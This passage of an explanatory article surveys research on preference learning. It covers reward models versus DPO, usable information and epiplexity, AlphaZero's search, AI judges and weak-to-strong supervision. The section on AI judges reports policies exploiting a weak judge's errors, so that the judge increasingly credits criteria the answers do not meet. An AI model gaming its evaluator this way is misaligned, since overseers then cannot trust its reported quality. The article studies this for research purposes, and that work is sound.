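GPT-4o might have favoured something about the policies trained with the reward model, so the researchers also measured how well each policy fitted the human comparisons while staying close to its starting point. The round with the reward model improved the directly trained policy by this measure too. Direct training is supposed to optimise this quantity, so it must have stopped short of the best solution, a possibility the data processing inequality allows.

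### Explanations that leave part of the gap

Swamy and colleagues examined six explanations. One is that a policy simply learns more from its own current outputs, a conclusion Tang and colleagues reached in 2024 after rejecting several alternatives. But in these experiments, a reward model trained on the old comparisons labels the new outputs. In principle, one could compute the best policy for that reward model without drawing any outputs. This explanation may describe what works, but it doesn't identify how the new outputs help.

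Redundant data might also make the best policy easier to find. Filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve, even though the original numbers already determine the solution. To test this, the researchers added posts from the imitation stage, had the policy summarise them and used the reward model to rank the summaries. This nearly tripled the training set but barely changed the win rate.

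Reward models might benefit more than policies do from comparisons of varied outputs. The human comparisons covered summaries from various policies, so the researchers built a narrower dataset from the starting policy's summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. Training with a reward model still improved the directly trained policy.

Other researchers had suggested that reward models are better at judging unfamiliar outputs. Swamy and colleagues compared a standard reward model with two that derive an output's score from token probabilities, one of them the scoring function implicit in DPO. On new comparisons similar to those used in training, the standard model was the most accurate and DPO's was the least. The models ranked in the same order when they were used to pick the best of many summaries written by a trained policy. The standard model's advantage on unfamiliar outputs therefore probably follows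 from its advantage on familiar ones, and that advantage still needs an explanation.

### Outputs that nobody compared

The remaining possibility is that direct training is worse at keeping the policy near its starting point. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea mathematically.

Suppose there are three possible summaries, A, B and C. The starting policy writes A and B equally often and never writes C, and people have compared only A and B, preferring A 80% of the time. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. A policy that writes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time has the right ratio, but so does one that writes A 4%, B 1% and C 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty draws outputs from the current policy, so the second policy would soon produce C and receive an infinite penalty,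 because the starting policy never writes C.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail unless the starting policy covers the outputs of every possible policy. This means that no policy makes any output more than a fixed number of times as likely as the starting policy does. Training through a reward model needs this limit to hold only for policies close to the starting one, which is a much weaker condition.

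One tested remedy trains on the labelled pairs with DPO and uses new, unlabelled outputs only to calculate the KL penalty. It beat DPO on summaries and on general chat. The new outputs carry no information about what people want, but they help by showing where the policy has drifted, which the labelled pairs can't show.

Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. In earlier work, adding a KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it, and some methods perform well without penalising departures from the starting policy. Their own experiments also used the same form of regularisation in both cases. This shared regularisation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reward model ranked pairs sampled from the policy itself, so the pairs covered the policy's likely outputs.

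### A simple evaluator narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. Checking a completed Sudoku may take a minute, while solving it may take an hour. If the rule for recognising a good summary is simple, a reward model can learn it from fewer comparisons than a policy would need to learn to write good summaries.

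A maze illustrates the difference between an evaluator and a policy. An evaluator only has to check that a route reaches the exit without going through a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction in every cell. In a maze of 400 cells with four possible directions in each, listing the right directions takes up to 800 bits. Once the evaluator has learned the rule, a search can use the rule and the map to work out the directions, which takes computing power but no further labels.

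By the same reasoning, the reward model narrows the search for a policy. Many policies may fit the comparisons, but only some of them are the best policy for a simple reward function. If 1,000 policies fit equally well and ten of them meet this condition, restricting the choice to those ten means the labels have to supply 6.6 fewer bits of information. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training through a simple reward model gives the same result as fitting the comparisons directly while considering only the policies that are best for some simple reward function. Nobody knows a convenient way to impose that restriction on direct training.

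The 6.6 bits come from the assumption that people's preferences follow a simple rule, not from the reward model's scores. This assumption is built into the design and training of the network, and if it is wrong, it can exclude the best policy.

A reward model the same size as the policy could in theory represent equally complicated functions, so it isn't obvious why it should learn a simple one. Swamy and colleagues point to evidence that training tends to find simple functions even in very large networks. In their experiments, reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, and much larger ones did no better. This suggests that the rule for judging summaries is fairly simple.

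Treating the policy as a reward model doesn't avoid the problem, because its token probabilities play the role of the action values Q(s, a) in reinforcement learning, so each has to reflect everything that might follow that token. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities is enough to turn a policy into a scoring function, but turning a scoring function into a policy requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

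#### Two predicted failures

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging an output is about as hard as producing it. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases.

In one experiment, the model had to summarise each post in two words. Writing a good summary that short is hardly more complicated than scoring one. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training examples. Training with a reward model raised the win rate of the directly trained policy by only about 1 point.

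In the other, the researchers replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure that counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the output in the same order. To score a summary accurately, the evaluator would have to know the human-written summary of that post, and a policy with that knowledge could copy it. Training with a reward model brought no improvement. A second pass of direct training raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

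Predicting where an effect will disappear is a stronger test than explaining where it occurs, but both experiments changed more than the difficulty of judging. In the ROUGE-L test, for instance, direct training used pairs made of the best and worst of 25 summaries, whereas in the main experiments only training with the reward model benefited from that selection.

The explanation also implies that the gap should vanish with enough comparisons, since they would eventually determine the best policy without help from a simple rule. The gap did not narrow, so this implication remains untested. Swamy and colleagues think the gap stayed constant because 93,000 comparisons are far too few.

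Nearly all the evidence comes from summaries of Reddit posts, written by models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. The gap may be smaller in larger models. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge code, and GRPO's lead over DPO shrank from 23.3 points with 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 points with 14 billion. GRPO presumably received correct verdicts on its new outputs there, so its lead may have had a different cause. Swamy and colleagues claim only to have found less evidence against their explanation than against the others, and their paper's later abstract presents it as the best supported.

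### Is the evaluator easier to learn because judging is easier?

A reward model that produces a separate score often ranks outputs more accurately than one that derives its scores from a policy's token probabilities. The generation-verification account is that the second kind has a harder task because it must also learn to produce good answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*.

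A policy can provably rank answers perfectly while hardly ever producing a correct one. Suppose it scores each answer by β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π₀ is the policy before training, and must score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ. Meeting this condition never requires the total probability of correct answers to grow by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ and β are both 0.1, that factor is about 2.7, so a policy that started with one correct answer in a billion could rank all answers correctly and still produce only about three correct ones in a billion.

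An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but computer scientists know of no fast general method for finding a valid one. Researchers trained two versions of Pythia-1B on pairs of valid and invalid routes. The version with a separate score ranked 98.0% of new pairs correctly. The version that scored routes by token probabilities ranked 99.3% correctly but couldn't produce a valid route.

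Razin and colleagues attribute the usual difference in accuracy to how each kind of reward model handles wording. Raising the probability of one sentence may leave the probability of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. A separate score depends on the network's internal representation, which is often similar for sentences with the same meaning. In their tests, reward models with a separate score did better on paraphrased and translated answers. Reward models that use probabilities did as well or better on maths and code, subjects that differed from the training data.

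These results weaken the claim that reward models learn to rank better because they don't have to generate. The Hamiltonian experiment still shows that recognising good answers can be easier than producing them, since the model learned to recognise valid routes but couldn't write one.

#### Better labels without new outputs

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also attribute much of the gap to the separate reward model. They used conversations with an assistant and models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and a larger reward model supplied the "true" preferences. A separate reward model trained on the resulting comparisons estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO did, and was better at finding the best and worst of up to 16 new answers.

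When the researchers flipped labels at random, DPO could memorise them, while the separate reward model stayed at chance. This fits the idea that a reward model with a single output favours simpler functions, an explanation that doesn't require judging to be easier than writing.

Their method, DP3O, uses the reward model without generating new outputs. It trains the policy on both the human choice of A over B and the reward model's estimate of how likely that choice was. A probability of 0.95 has a stronger effect on the policy than one of 0.55. The table shows the 2.8-billion-parameter model's average win rates, in percent, against the starting model's answers and the preferred answers in the dataset.

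| Training | No flipped labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original labels | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O, with the reward model's probabilities | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| DPO on new outputs, after three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

Without flipped labels, the probabilities alone recovered about half of the advantage that three rounds of new outputs gave. The reward model had computed those probabilities from the same comparisons and starting weights, so they added no information, but they put the existing information in a form from which DPO could learn more.

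The advantage reverses when enough of the labels are wrong. If 45% are wrong, each label carries at most about 0.007 bits. A reward model trained on them makes many mistakes, and using it to pick the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of several new outputs passes those mistakes on to the policy. After three rounds, the policy did far worse than one trained directly on the same labels.

### When one of the models is too limited

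The equivalence theorems assume that the reward model and the policy can represent the right functions. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when this assumption fails. The results in this table assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the best policy? | Which method does better? |
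|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | Training through the reward model, or neither |
| No | Yes | DPO, or neither |
| No | No, and both have the same limits | Neither |
| No | No, and their limits differ | Depends on the task |

The second row is the closest to a generation-verification gap. If the policy network can't represent the best policy, reinforcement learning finds the representable policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty. DPO finds the one whose scores best fit the comparisons, which may be a different policy. The third row shows the opposite risk. A reward model that is too simple discards information that DPO could have used, and reinforcement learning can't recover it.

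Shi and colleagues also consider a version of DPO that receives true preferences on the policy's new outputs. This version can beat both other methods in the fourth row, but it can't always match training through a reward model in the second. New labels give the policy more information, but in the second row the policy network is the limiting factor.

With a limited number of comparisons, reward learning can have an advantage even if both networks can represent everything they need to. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only k of d possible features. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of the order of d/n, while reward learning can keep its error to the order of

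√(k · log d / n)

Suppose 5 of 10,000 features matter and there are 50,000 comparisons. Ignoring constant factors, the error is at least 0.2 for DPO and at most about 0.03 for reward learning. This is a mathematical example of Swamy and colleagues' proposal that the reward model needs less data because the reward is simple. It also supports their expectation that the advantage is temporary. As the number of comparisons grows, the lower bound on DPO's error shrinks faster than the upper bound for reward learning, and with these numbers the formulas no longer guarantee an advantage beyond about 2 million comparisons.

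### Worked solutions or verdicts on one's own attempts

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove an advantage for evaluators without assuming that judging is easier than generating. They compare two ways of training a model to solve problems within a budget of H tokens. In one, the model imitates n correct solutions written by an expert. In the other, it writes n solutions itself and an evaluator scores them.

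The reward is 0 for each token before the model reaches the right answer and 1 for each token after that, so a model with a budget of 10,000 tokens that finds the answer after 2,000 earns 8,000. With a budget of H tokens and n training examples, imitation falls short of the best achievable reward by on the order of H/√n in the worst case, while a simple method that uses the scores falls short by only about H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the gap between the two methods grows like √H.

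The result requires the pretrained model's solutions to the same problem to vary a lot in reward, for instance because some are much longer than others. The model must also have a reasonable chance of writing a solution somewhat better than its own average. Variety makes imitation harder, because the learner has to reproduce many different ways of reaching an answer, including slow ones. But it helps methods that use scores, because the scores identify the better attempts. In experiments with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, imitation did worse when the model's solutions varied more.

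Setlur and colleagues' result is consistent with the data processing inequality because the scores are new information from outside the model. A trained verifier may score further attempts, but it first has to learn from those n scores. Although a worked solution carries far more bits than a score, the scores help more because they concern the model's own attempts and depend only on how soon each one succeeds.

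## How computation makes information usable

The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program can implement AlphaZero's training loop. The resulting network has tens of millions of weights and, combined with search, plays at a superhuman level. It was trained without human games, so it isn't obvious where the skill came from. Finzi and colleagues argue that the standard measures of information can't explain this because they don't account for the computation required.

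### Why the standard measures find almost nothing

Since the fixed rules of chess have no entropy in Shannon's sense, the only uncertain input to AlphaZero's training is the random numbers that set the starting weights and vary the moves in self-play. Computers usually generate such numbers from a short seed. Once the seed is fixed, the rest of the training is a calculation with one possible result, and a calculation can't increase entropy:

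H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)

With a seed of 128 bits, the finished weights have an entropy of at most 128 bits, and none of those bits concern chess.

Kolmogorov complexity applies to fixed objects as well as uncertain ones. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has a low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. For any program f,

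K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant. The complexity of AlphaZero's weights therefore can't exceed the combined length of the rules, the training program and the seed by more than a constant. That is a tiny fraction of the megabytes that the weights take up.

Both results are correct, but they assume an observer with unlimited time, who wouldn't need AlphaZero. A short program can play chess perfectly by following every legal move and every reply to the end of the game, then choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. At a billion billion positions per second, visiting each once would take more than 10²¹ years. A player with a few minutes per move can use the trained network but not the perfect program, and neither measure captures this difference.

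### What a Sudoku determines and what a solver can use

In a 4-by-4 Sudoku, each row, column and 2-by-2 box contains the digits 1 to 4. Suppose the top row starts with 1 and 2, its last two cells are empty, and the last column has a 3 in its third row.

These clues determine both empty cells. The last cell of the top row can't be 3, so it must be 4, which leaves 3 for the cell beside it. Suppose Ben only has time to look at that third cell and cross out the digits already in its row, column and box. He can rule out 1 and 2, but has to guess between 3 and 4. If Anna fills in the 4 first, Ben can immediately write the 3. Her entry followed from the clues, but Ben could use it without having to work it out himself.

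Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information for an observer like Ben. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. A rule f takes what the observer sees, x, and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best available rule:

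H_V(Y | X) = min E[−log₂ f[x](y)], over all f in V

Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with seeing nothing, written ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The set V must allow the observer to ignore x, so that seeing x never makes the observer's best prediction worse. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

To apply this to Ben, suppose Anna randomly relabels the four digits before giving him the puzzle, so that each digit is equally likely to belong in the third cell.

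| | Clues only | Clues and Anna's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's uncertainty before looking | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Ben's uncertainty after looking | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Usable information | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Mutual information | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Anna's processing doubles the usable information without changing the mutual information. Xu and colleagues give decryption as a larger example. An encrypted message can contain all the information in the original text, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it.

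They describe such cases as violations of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that processing creates no new information but makes existing information more usable. The inequality concerns mutual information, which stays at 2 bits in the Sudoku.

### Epiplexity: structure for an observer with limited time

Usable information is always about a chosen target, such as the third cell. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity, a measure that needs no target. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

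The definition considers every program P that runs within a time limit T and assigns a probability to each possible dataset. One could send a dataset X to somebody else by sending the program, which takes |P| bits, and then the data in a code based on the program's probabilities, which takes about log₂ 1/P(X) bits. The best program, P*, minimises the expected total:

P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

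The two parts of that total are the epiplexity S and the time-bounded entropy H:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity measures the patterns worth putting into the program, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to the observer. For a million coin tosses, the best program is very short because it only has to assign every sequence the same probability, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the time-bounded entropy is a million bits. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either.

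A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. If it turns 128 random bits into a million, the Shannon entropy stays at 128 bits. But for an observer without enough time to break the generator, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. Computation can therefore produce a lot of apparent information with almost nothing in it to learn. This result assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

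#### Estimating it from a loss curve

Nobody can search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information the training put into them. At each step i, the network gives the next piece of data Zᵢ a probability before training on it. The estimate adds up how much more surprising each piece was at that point than it is to the final network, P_M:

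|P| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ))

This quantity is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens, the area is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. If the data follow a simple pattern and the loss drops from 5 to 0 within 1,000 tokens, the area is only about 2,500 bits. For random data the loss never falls, so the area is zero. The researchers try networks of different sizes and use the one that gives the shortest total description within the computing budget.

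The area is a rough estimate of epiplexity. A more rigorous method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the KL divergences between the two. It usually takes 2 to 10 times as long and gives values several times lower, but the two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more structure. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that training a network directly to increase epiplexity would require a signal that takes little compute for each batch of data, which neither method naturally provides.

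#### Rules 15, 30 and 54

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained networks to predict the final row from the first.

| Rule | A cell's new value | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
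|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | Low | High |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if at least one neighbour is 1 | High | Medium |

Under rule 15, the 48 reversals cancel, so the final row is the first row shifted by 48 places. The networks learned this quickly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling as the researchers used more computing power. This rule produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network can learn how they behave without calculating every step. The three programs are about equally long and need the same amount of computing, but only rule 54 produced much for a network to learn.

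A second experiment with rule 54 shows that this complicated structure was a substitute for computing time. Some networks predicted row 64 directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. With small computing budgets, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity grew with the budget. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

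Finzi and colleagues interpret AlphaZero in the same way. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfectly, so the best strategy would contain little information. A good player with limited time needs many patterns and judgements, which AlphaZero's training produces through computation. They argue by analogy, since they measured epiplexity for cellular automata and records of chess games but not for AlphaZero's own training.

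### How tree search adds training targets

A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so its result carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. AlphaZero's tree search also produces a full list of move probabilities, π, at every position. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search changes them to 10%, 15% and 75%. The KL divergence measures the size of this correction:

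Σ π · log₂(π/p) ≈ 1.8 bits

Corrections of this size at 80 positions would total about 140 bits in one game. The corrections shrink as the network's probabilities approach those of the search.

A reader commenting on Dwarkesh Patel's blog similarly estimates that AlphaGo received "hundreds of bits per rollout" by learning to imitate its own search. That description fits AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero better than the original AlphaGo, whose policy didn't train on its search.

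The program computes π from the rules, its current weights and random numbers, so these bits can't be new information about chess in Shannon's sense. Suppose White can force checkmate in three moves by sacrificing the queen, but the network gives the sacrifice a probability of only 1%. The rules already determine that the sacrifice wins. If the search follows this line as far as checkmate, the rules supply the winning score, and later simulations choose the sacrifice more often. Training then raises the probability that the network gives the sacrifice, here and in similar positions.

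An 800-simulation search can build on the results of millions of earlier searches because those searches have already improved the network. The knowledge stored in the network also reduces the amount of search needed during play. Silver and colleagues report that in the match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. Evaluating a position with a large network takes far more computation, so the lower count doesn't mean that AlphaZero used less computing power.

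A simulator's code removes the need for other knowledge only if the learner has time to run it far enough. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the learner has the code, but in the rule 54 experiment the drop came only above a certain computing budget. AlphaZero had the rules of chess from the start, but it still had something to learn because no computer can play out every possible game.

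Search can also produce errors. Most simulations stop before the end of the game and rely on the network's own estimate, so π can repeat the network's mistakes. The final results of games correct some of these errors, but Zhou and Riis's Nim experiments show that they don't always do so, even when a short, fast program could calculate every answer.

### Structure that may not help

Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn, whether or not it is useful for a given task. Finzi and colleagues measured it for two versions of a dataset of online chess games. In one, each record gave the moves and then the final board, which follows easily from the moves. In the other, the board came first, so the network had to work out what moves could have led to it. The second version had higher epiplexity with larger computing budgets.

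The researchers then trained both networks further on two new tasks. The network that had learned from boards first was better at judging which side was ahead, but there was no clear difference between the two at choosing the best move in chess puzzles.

The theory also guarantees much less structure than the experiments suggest. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This growth is very slow, so the evidence for large amounts of structure in real data comes from their experimental estimates.

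*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) points to another limitation. Epiplexity describes how much structure an observer could extract in principle, regardless of how the learning happens. The loss-curve estimates come from real training runs, but the formal definition uses the best possible program, which training methods may never find.

### Information that a network receives but doesn't use

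Yueksel (2026), in *Verification with Transfer*, measured this gap between the information a network receives and the information it uses. A learner has to find a hidden answer of k bits. A verifier accepts or rejects complete answers, so if all answers are equally likely, finding the right one with certainty can take 2ᵏ − 1 checks, or 1,023 checks for ten bits.

The learner can also solve easier source tasks, each of which reveals one bit. In the experiments, this bit shows whether some of the hidden bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. Each bit of the answer depends on the hidden bits in the same way. If the source tasks give seven bits of information about a ten-bit answer, only eight candidates remain, and seven checks are enough to identify the right one.

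Yueksel measured how many of the delivered bits a network used by comparing the probability it assigned to the right answer with the probability an ideal solver would assign. Suppose the answer has six bits and the source tasks deliver four of them. An ideal solver then assigns the right answer a probability of 1/4. A network that assigns it only 1/16 has used two of the four bits.

Yueksel trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with 400,000 weights each. Each number of hidden bits had three sets of tasks.

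| Hidden bits | Delivered information that the network used |
|---|---|
| 5 | All |
| 6 | 84% |
| 7 | 49% |
| 8 | 14% |
| 11 | None |

With eight hidden bits, the network averaged 20.9 guesses, compared with 1.8 for an ideal solver. Yueksel tried eight configurations at this size, some with wider networks or longer training, and none used all the information.

The unused information wasn't inherently hard to use. Odd-or-even relations form a system of linear equations, which an ordinary program can solve almost instantly for 11 hidden bits. Even a program that isn't given the relations can work them out from a few examples. According to Yueksel's formula, 21 fully labelled ones would be enough in 99.9% of cases.

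This exposes a weakness in Xu and colleagues' definition. If V contains every predictor the transformer could represent, the information may count as usable even though training never finds the weights needed to use it. Finzi and colleagues also object that the definition can limit the time needed to apply a predictor but not the time needed to find it. Epiplexity was designed with a single limit on both.

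Yueksel didn't find out what makes some bits harder to use. In the first experiments, the network used all the information only when it could calculate each answer bit from at most two known bits. Yueksel predicted before a further test that the network would use at least 95% of the information in new tasks of this kind, but it used only 66–69%. With four times as much training, it recovered more bits in three of the test's six task sets, so some of the failures came from too little training.

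The theory is better supported than the experiments. A proof checker verified almost all the numbered results, assuming two published theorems, but the measurements come from a few small networks and artificial tasks. Yueksel explicitly makes no claim about pretrained language models. The experiments still give an unusually clear example of information being delivered but not used, because the ideal solver provides an exact standard for comparison.

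### Facts that no calculation can settle

Now suppose Anna removes the 3 from the last column of the Sudoku, and the other clues allow the top row to end in either 3 then 4 or 4 then 3. A faster solver can prove that both solutions are valid, but can't work out which one Anna had in mind. Her answer would supply 1 bit that the puzzle doesn't contain.

More computation can't always reduce uncertainty about people's preferences either. Suppose Carla has to choose between two replies to a complaint, one blunt and one gentle. Computation can help check whether each reply is accurate and find patterns in how similar people have chosen. But if everything known about Carla is equally true of many other people, and 70% of them prefer the gentle reply, even a perfect predictor is left with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about her choice. Reducing that uncertainty requires new information, such as Carla's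 own answer.

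## AI judges, majority votes and random rewards

Researchers have reported large gains from some training methods that use no new human labels or reward rule. Every reward comes instead from an AI judge given written principles, a weaker model, the policy's own most common answer, or a random number generator, which provides no outside information about the task.

### Principles and rubrics

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmlessness. The team wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a principle, and rewrote it. The team then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge picked the one in each pair that better fitted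 a principle. The team trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores as the reward for training the assistant further.

People still wrote the principles and more than 40,000 of the harmful requests, and the reward model also learned from about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. The principles can be short because the judge has already learned from pretraining what people usually mean by "harmful".

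An AI judge can compare two answers or score one at a time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) notes that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models being compared, while single scores can miss small differences.

A rubric splits the judgement into criteria. Suppose a rubric for replies about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 2 for asking when the pain began and 1 for plain language. A reply that meets only the first and third criteria earns 6 of the 8 points, a reward of 0.75.

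*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, including several on rubrics. In one experiment, reversing the criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, so rubrics pass the test for sources. Rubrics can also carry information from other human work. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, policies scored 35.9 when the rubrics drew on reference answers and 32.0 when they didn't.

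A policy can exploit a judge's mistakes, as it can a reward model's. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on medical rubrics with a weak judge, the share of criteria the judge newly credited that the answers didn't really meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. A more accurate judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. With a strong judge, there was no such trend, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

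AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than it would if their errors were independent. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that a panel of nine leading models was equivalent to about two independent votes.

### How many true labels a judge can save

AI judges also measure how good a model is, and here there is an exact limit on what they can contribute. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a developer who wants to know how often a model's answers are right. The judge's verdicts are cheap but may be biased, so the developer also buys n true labels to correct them:

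estimate = average verdict on the unlabelled answers + average of (true score − verdict) on the n labelled answers

The true score and the judge's verdict are each 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". If ρ is the correlation between them, any unbiased method needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many true labels as the developer would need without a judge. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a matching rule of thumb that a predictor explaining half of the variation roughly halves the required sample.

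By the theorem, ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. The judge can then reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts the developer collects.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge grades 900 of the answers correctly. In a favourable case, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones. The squared correlation between its grades and the true labels, ρ², is then 0.44, so 556 true labels combined with the judge's grades can estimate the model's accuracy as precisely as 1,000 true labels alone. Only true labels can show that half of the judge's flags are wrong.

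In a less favourable case, the judge flags 40 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. It still grades 85% of the answers correctly, but ρ² is only 0.07, and the developer needs 928 true labels instead of 1,000.

The theorem assumes that the developer picks the answers to label at random. It also matters less when grading is much easier than answering, because a judge can then be more accurate than the model it grades. In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, Dorner and colleagues found that AI judges could save more than half of the labels only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The savings were somewhat larger when the judges gave graded verdicts instead of yes-or-no ones.

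Using a judge's answers in place of true labels can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, model A answers 88 and model B answers 92, and both models are right wherever the judge is. Scored against the judge's answers, A gets 96 because it shares 12 of the judge's 16 mistakes, while B gets 92 because it shares only 8. A policy that learned to agree with this judge completely would get 84 answers right, fewer than either model does now.

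### Learning from a weaker model

A model trained on a weaker model's answers doesn't have to copy all of them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They compared the student's score with those of the small model and a large model trained on true labels, and measured how much of the gap between those two the student closed. If the small model scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model trained on true labels 80%, the student has closed half the gap.

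On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model closed nearly 80% of the gap between that model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. This result used a loss that favored GPT-4's confident predictions even when they disagreed with the labels. For reward models, ordinary training closed only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues warned that their results could be too optimistic, because pretraining text contains many examples of people doing these tasks but may contain far fewer examples of tasks that no person can do.

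A student model can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on. Suppose a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 10% wrong at random. The student already represents whether a review is favourable, so it only has to learn from the labels that this is the feature to report. No simple rule predicts the random errors, so the student doesn't learn them unless it memorises individual reviews. But if the weak model takes every sarcastic review literally, the labels match the literal wording more closely than they match the reviewer's opinion, and the student may learn the mistake.

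Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a formula for predictions of numbers:

student's error ≤ weak model's error − misfit

The errors are mean squared differences from the truth, and the misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and its labels. If the weak model's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. The proof assumes that the functions the student can learn form a convex set (any weighted average of two of them is also in the set), that the truth is one of them, and that training finds the one closest to the labels. Moving from a point outside a convex set to the nearest point in it reduces the distance to every point in the set, including the truth.

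A student that can reproduce every weak label has a misfit of zero and gains nothing. The improvement therefore comes from pretraining, which makes the truth easy to represent and the supervisor's errors hard.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) went further by using no supervisor. Its method searches for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from the others. On three tasks, including recognising correct maths solutions, training on these labels worked as well as training on true ones. The method can't find a standard that the pretrained model hasn't learned, such as one user's arbitrary taste in poems.

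Reinforcement learning is riskier with a weak supervisor, because training pushes the policy toward answers that the supervisor overrates. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### The policy's own majority vote

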